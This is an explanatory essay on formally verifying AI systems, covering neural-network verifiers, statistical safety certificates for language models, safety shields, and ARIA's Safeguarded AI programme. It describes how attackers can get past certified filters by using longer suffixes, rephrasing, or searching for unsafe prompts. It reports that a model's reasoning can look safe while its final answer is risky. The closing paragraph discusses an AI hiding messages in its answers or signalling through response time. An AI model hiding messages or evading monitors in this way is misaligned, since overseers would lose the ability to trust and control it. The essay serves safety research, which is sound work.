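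In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about an AI-written proof. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the English one. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. It compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who reads Lean would notice this quickly, but other statements take much longer to check. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard knew of nobody who had checked all of them.

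Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. If one of the groups had the wrong definition, the list would probably omit a real group, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning does not apply to the sorting program, because leaving out a requirement makes a specification easier to prove.

The Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For one paper, on a 1960 conjecture in algebra, the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture.

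The second question is whether the code compiles. People should test this in a sandbox, because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other two questions, whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Listing the axioms and running comparator address the first question, and checking the code with independent kernels addresses the second. When Buzzard wrote the post, nobody had systematically done all these checks on OpenAI's theorems, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

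## Verifying the neural network itself

Containment verification treats the model as an unknown, but software can also try to prove properties of the network's own arithmetic. Such a proof needs the network's weights and applies only to those weights, so further training requires a new proof.

### Regions of inputs

Write f for the network, X for a region of inputs and Y for a set of acceptable outputs. Most verified properties have the form:

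For every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

The standard example of neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks take five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and score five possible pieces of advice. One property to verify is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network's advice is not "no conflict".

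For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in a given photo by at most a small amount ε, and Y contains the outputs that give the photo's correct label. The property only requires that small changes to one photo of a stop sign do not change the label, so nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like.

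### Two units by hand

Many networks alternate additions and multiplications with a simple nonlinear step, ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. Consider a network with two such units and inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 3. Interval bounds track the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation ignores that h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.

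Splitting on which units are active gives an exact answer, because within each case the network is linear:

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which proves that y ≤ 3. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice the number is usually far smaller, because many combinations are impossible and some units stay active or inactive throughout the region.

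### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Guy Katz and colleagues avoided many of these cases in *Reluplex* (2017), which handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. To check that y ≤ 3, Reluplex searches for an input that makes y larger than 3. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and at first lets a unit's output differ from the value its input determines. For example, it might try x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 2, although both units should then output 0. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method is fast in practice because many problems do not need these splits.

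Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 0 if this condition holds and 1 if it fails. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) rules out fractional inputs, because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these values 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

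This result concerns the worst case. The latest annual competition for these tools included 100 puzzles encoded in this way, each with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with better bounds. Instead of two numbers for each unit, it tracks linear functions of the inputs. If z lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units in the example gives

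y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds do not account for. This proves y ≤ 3 without splitting, but not y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, and that case needs no further split. If h₁ is active, the verifier also splits on h₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The verifier therefore examines three cases instead of four. On a large network, good bounds can remove most of the cases.

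The α and β in the name are numbers that the software adjusts to tighten the bounds. For instance, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1, so the software can search for the α that gives the tightest bounds without risking a false proof. The β values bring the conditions from each split into the bounds. These calculations run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard versions must fit all the weights and bounds on one GPU, and they adapt techniques from model training to divide them among several.

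### What the tools can verify in 2026

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
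| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

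A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, probably because small changes to an image leave most units fixed as active or inactive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply computed values together and use other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these transformers to two or three layers, and the simplified networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

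Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% keep the correct label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that, in theory, any network has a close approximation for which simple interval bounds are enough, but the approximation is likely to be exponentially large.

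The verifiers are also complicated programs with bugs. The competition recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. It recorded one such answer from α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, but that benchmark could not have exposed a faulty prover because it contains almost no properties known to be false. ACT gave ten bad answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that separate software can check, as proof assistants do.

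Another problem is that most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A property that holds only by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail on a real machine. Ladner and colleagues check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of standard software, and they warn that answers very close to a boundary can still depend on such details.

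### Computation and specification

Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, is about 500 times larger than VGG-16 and about a million times larger than the vision transformers in the competition. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters. A language model runs once for every token it writes and takes each token back in as input, so bounds that are slightly loose after one token may be useless after a hundred. Its inputs are sequences of words, which do not form a convenient region around one example.

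The competition's sentence filters avoid most of these difficulties. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes the list as input. The classifier might, for example, recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The region X is the smallest box that contains several rewordings of one question. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but another rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

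More computing power and better algorithms may reduce the computational obstacle. AI may help develop those algorithms, since Vibecheck, which finished second in the competition, was written in two months with Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

To prove that a model never asserts something it believes to be false, a developer would have to define the set Y in terms of the model's beliefs, and nobody knows how to define those exactly in terms of weights and activations. A faster verifier would not solve this problem. Local robustness avoids it by taking the right answer from a labelled example, and some work on language models does the same. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal fairness certificates for small changes such as replacing a word with a synonym. A model could give the same dishonest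 answer to every version of a question and still pass such a test.

Some useful properties of language models have exact definitions, such as never producing a tool call that emails a stranger. But the agent framework can already enforce that property, so there is little reason to prove it about the weights. The properties that would most need a proof about the network generally have no exact definition yet.

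### Guarantees about probabilities

Since proofs about every input are out of reach for large models, researchers have tried to prove weaker claims. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, works with a classifier of any size. The developer adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The most common answer then stays the same for every input within distance

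R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. The guarantee applies to the classifier with noise, not to the original, and it holds only with high confidence because the developer estimates the probabilities from samples.

A word can't be altered by a small amount of noise, so methods for text change or delete tokens, or add noise to the numbers that represent them. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a deterministic method that deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request when nothing has been added to it, adding up to d tokens to the end can't hide the request, because one of the shortened versions is the original. An attacker can still use a longer ending or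 rephrase the request.

Guarantees for single messages also weaken over a conversation. If a model has at least a 99% chance of being safe on each turn, whatever came before, the simple lower bound on its chance of staying safe for all 100 turns of a conversation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To improve this bound, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups conversations into types and bounds how safety changes within and between them.

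#### Exact bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a given check. The bounds hold with certainty, unlike estimates from samples. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one according to the model's next-token probabilities.

Suppose somebody asks a model for a woman's email address, and the check fails any response that contains a private address:

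1. The model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with "Her" with probability 0.3, and with something else otherwise. The bounds on the probability of passing are still 0 and 1.
2. BEAVER follows the "Sorry" branch and finds complete responses without an address, with a total probability of 0.55. The lower bound rises to 0.55.
3. It follows the "Her" branch and finds responses that contain a private address, with a total probability of 0.2. The upper bound falls to 0.8.

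If the developer requires a 90% chance of passing, BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky without exploring the remaining 25% of the probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For toxic language, it certified 279 of 300 prompts as risky for Llama 3.3 70B and one as safe, leaving 20 undecided. For Qwen3 4B, it certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes. Across the five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity as a sampling method with the same budget, because sampling often produces the same response more than once.

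The responses were at most 32 tokens long, so the results do not cover harmful text that comes later. The results also assume that the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. A response counts as toxic if Detoxify, another learned classifier, marks it as toxic. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check.

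They also used BEAVER to test whether a model's reasoning reliably predicts its answer. They sampled reasoning from two models on ten coding prompts. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. The test was small, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed those risks.

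#### Confidence intervals for conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) present C3LLM, a method that requires only sending messages to a model and reading its replies. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they wrote 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then drew 50 random conversations from each of several distributions, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer.

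With random questions and occasional jailbreak prompts, the median interval for cybercrime was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old, but Claude's results show how much the interval depends on the distribution of questions. Its median interval rose to 20% to 47% when the questions followed links towards the harmful goal. Both of Claude's intervals can be correct because they describe different conversations.

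Fifty conversations are also too few to show that a model is very safe. Even if none of them produces a harmful answer, the interval extends up to 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a harmful answer. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so mistakes by GPT-4o could make it too high or too low.

#### Writing down the distribution

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. A Lumos program describes a graph of related questions or facts, draws random parts of it and turns them into prompts. The language ensures that the draws are independent, as the statistics require, and a reader can see from the program exactly which prompts a certificate covers. For a program that generated driving scenes with right turns in rain, the certificate showed with high confidence that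 the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification of this kind is the strongest guarantee available for deployed language models. That may be true of what a model writes, but a whole system can have a stronger guarantee, because a formally verified framework can rule out some of an agent's actions entirely.

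| Method | Inputs covered | What an attacker can do outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Everything within distance R of one input | Make a larger change, which may alter the answer |
| BEAVER | One exact prompt | Change a word, after which the bounds no longer apply |
| C3LLM | Random conversations from a fixed set of questions | Ask other questions, or choose the worst conversation on purpose |
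| Lumos | Random prompts from the distribution in the program | Use prompts that the program never or rarely generates |

These methods are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. Wadhwa and colleagues combined requests for private email addresses with adversarial instructions and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the combinations were risky for every model. That finding is at least as worrying when a clever attacker chooses the prompts, since they can use one of the risky ones. But even if 99.9% of prompts were safe, an attacker could search for an unsafe one and use it every time.

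### Proofs based on interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. Researchers who understand the mechanism may be able to prove something about the network without examining every case. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest.

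With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, testing every input would take about 16.8 million runs. If the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and then copying it to the output, software can instead check how strongly the network prefers each number to each smaller one, for about 2,000 pairs, and then check the copying. From these results it can calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the method also tests explanations.

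The main difficulty is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Its small, apparently random contributions usually cancel, but the proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once. The assumed errors accumulate from step to step until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

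Their transformers had one layer and lacked some standard components of language models, including the layers that usually hold most of the weights. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. For the group they studied most closely, the proof ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both tasks have exact answers and few enough inputs to test them all, so the proofs mainly demonstrate the method. For a language model, researchers would need a far more complete explanation of the weights and a formal statement of what to prove.

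## Guarantees about effects in the physical world

Engineers can guarantee some of the behavior of a car or drone controlled by a neural network without verifying the network itself, which is hard. They put a small, formally verified filter between the network and the machine. The filter allows an action only if a safe fallback will still be available afterwards. The proof covers every action the network could propose, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights. It relies on a mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings will respond, and that description can be wrong.

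### Leaving enough room to brake

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The car's speed is v, its distance from the obstacle is d, and full braking reduces its speed by b every second. Stopping takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. The filter therefore requires that after every action

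v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Suppose the network chooses an acceleration every half second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 52 metres left. If the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter rejects the action, because the car would reach 21 m/s with 41.75 metres left and need 44.1 metres to stop. If the network proposes holding the same speed, the filter allows it, because the car would have 42 metres left and need 40 to stop. Half a second later, holding the speed again would leave only 32 metres, so the filter overrides the network and brakes. This slows the car to 17.5 m/s with 32.6 metres left, and it needs 30.6 to stop.

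The car had 2 metres to spare both before and after braking. To see why, write m = d − v²/(2b) for the spare distance. During full braking, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate b, so

dm/dt = −v + (v/b)·b = 0.

If m is nonnegative when braking starts, it stays nonnegative until the car stops. Full braking is therefore always an allowed action, and the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes. Engineers call a function like m a barrier function.

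Real brakes take time to respond. If the car holds its speed for t seconds before they take effect, the condition becomes

vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

With a delay of half a second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, or 54.35 metres if it could still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay. A proof that left out the delay would be valid only for a car whose brakes respond instantly.

The car is a hybrid system because the network makes discrete decisions while the car moves continuously. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's research group, can check proofs about much more complicated hybrid systems. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and Platzer used such proofs to limit a learning agent to verified actions while its observations matched the model. When they stop matching, the proof no longer applies, and the agent tries to return to conditions the model covers.

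### Shields and backup controllers

Software can also work out the filter automatically. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time, and generate a filter that they call a shield. For a safety property and a model with finitely many states, the shield depends on the largest set W of safe states such that

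every state in W has an action whose possible next states are all in W.

Software can find W by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing any state where every action might lead outside the set. An action is then allowed if all its possible next states are in W. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield either gives the learning agent a list of safe actions before each decision or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

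*Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that a shield treats the controller as a black box and intervenes only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification. Because a shield can substitute its own actions, it can also enforce some liveness properties, such as a robot returning to its charger again and again, provided the model includes a way for the robot to reach the charger.

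The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a complete backup controller. A complex controller runs the machine until the machine is about to leave the region from which a simple, trusted controller can recover. The trusted controller then takes over. In the car, it just brakes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a version for controllers that nobody can analyse. Software predicts the next two steps and switches to the backup if they would take the machine outside the recoverable region. Each check covers only a short period, however long the machine runs.

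The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-avoidance system works on the same principle. It keeps calculating a recovery manoeuvre and takes control when the pilot has almost run out of room to perform it. By mid-2019, less than five years after the US Air Force introduced it, the system had been credited with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. This is good evidence that a last-moment override can work on a fast and complicated machine. However, the system corrects human pilots rather than a learned controller, and the evidence is a flight record, not a proof.

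### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for much more capable AI systems. A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule that the car must not hit the obstacle, and the verifier produces the proof about m. Without a world model, a specification can restrict only what the AI outputs, not what happens as a result.

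Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
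| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing based on the system's responses |
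| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting with likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
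| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough. A single system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its sensors more rigorously than the people around it. The world model can allow a range of human behaviour, such as a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s, so it does not have to predict what each person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in that range.

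The proposed applications vary enormously in difficulty. They include translating C into Rust, driving cars, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and stabilising the climate.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed, with £59 million. ARIA (2024) planned for the programme to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, develop AI that could use the tools, and apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks. ARIA hoped to show that AI could be useful while acting only through a verified "gatekeeper", and so to build agreement that powerful AI should always work this way.

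In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's funding. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

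Ammann, who is now the director, divides the programme into two areas, tooling and applications. Researchers in the tooling area are developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and a database where many AI agents can store and check proofs at once. They are also working on how people can audit specifications and who should decide which risks are acceptable. One hope is that AI can find functions like m for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, such as a neural network controlling a power grid. A small trusted checker would then confirm that each function works.

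The largest current application is ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which seeks three to six teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds for six weeks, an independent group attacks the result for one week, and the team spends the last week reviewing what happened. This testing is necessary because a specification may be incomplete and trusted components may fail. The proofs also do not address attackers who deceive staff, exploit bad settings, compromise suppliers or use physical leaks. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind its proofs are meant to prevent.

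Results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing applications with companies. ARIA planned to start the first cybersecurity projects in September 2026. On an undated funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency promises to name the chosen teams "in the coming months". Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems, but the programme ends in late 2027 and most of its evidence will probably be about software.

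### Does the model match the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this approach will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. The argument has four main premises:

1. Proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the physical world only through a model.
2. Models of the most serious threats are too incomplete.
3. Even a complete model would need data about the starting conditions that nobody can collect.
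4. AI will not solve these problems until it is too late.

Both sides accept the first premise. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

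Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. How much this helps depends on whether the assumptions are easier to check than the original question. They are easier to check for the car, because engineers can measure braking rates and delays, but not for a chatbot that must never mislead anyone.

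#### Incomplete models

Ammann's main reply to the second premise is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The proof about the car still holds if the brakes are stronger than b, because m then grows during braking. Engineers therefore need only a lower limit on the braking rate. If a wet road could reduce it to 3 m/s², the filter would require 67 metres instead of 40 at 20 m/s. The car would drive more cautiously than it usually needs to, but the guarantee would hold on both dry and wet roads.

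This is much harder in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann proposes checking only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. A virus that cannot enter cells cannot infect anyone, so this check would not require simulating the body. It would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss poisons, which can cause harm without infecting a cell. Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for now.

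Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Proving that a machine makes only approved sequences requires a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, but not a model of the human body. People still have to decide which sequences are safe.

#### Unreliable data

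To illustrate the third premise, Dickson points out that Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a cautious model needs only limits on the starting conditions. If the car's distance sensor could be wrong by 2 metres, the filter can subtract 2 metres from every reading. This works when small errors have small effects, but in a chaotic system they grow quickly, and the limits soon become too wide to be useful. Ammann agrees that the approach suits well-understood domains where chaos does not dominate, such as power grids and supply chains.

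Proponents also offer probabilities instead of certainty. If a controller is proved safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability of staying safe as at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. Being 99% sure of an hour's safety requires ε to be below about one in 3.6 million. Engineers must estimate ε from experience, so Dickson is right that the final figure is partly an estimate. Shorter periods are easier to guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it for another period.

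Another defence is to monitor the model's assumptions and switch to a backup when observations contradict them. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can detect when the model is wrong. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, monitoring may detect the error too late. Suppose the filter is designed for a braking rate of 5 m/s², and the car reaches a slippery patch at 20 m/s, 40 metres from an obstacle. If the car can now brake at only 3 m/s², it will still hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even if the monitor detects the problem at once.

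#### Help from AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not to transform modelling, because experts had already spent decades on it. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, as the work on compiled libraries showed. There is much less evidence that AI can produce reliable models of biology or human behaviour. Ammann wants AI to draft models and find surprising cases, while people audit the results.

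Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work for a machine its owner can inspect, but a person using a chatbot over the internet would have to trust the company or an outside inspector.

#### Narrow tasks and powerful AI

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI to argue that they are important. Ammann accepts that the method is unpromising for chatbots and does not present it as a complete solution to AI risk. The hope is that many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, would together limit the damage that a hostile person or AI could do. This is a reasonable argument for using the method to protect a power grid, but such applications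 do not make a general-purpose assistant safe.

Ammann also proposes a way to use an AI that might hide harmful messages in its answers. If software can prove that an answer is both correct and the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Another commenter points out that the AI could still send information through its response time. Most tasks people give to AI, such as writing a program or a report, also have many acceptable answers, so the AI would still have plenty of choice about what to write.
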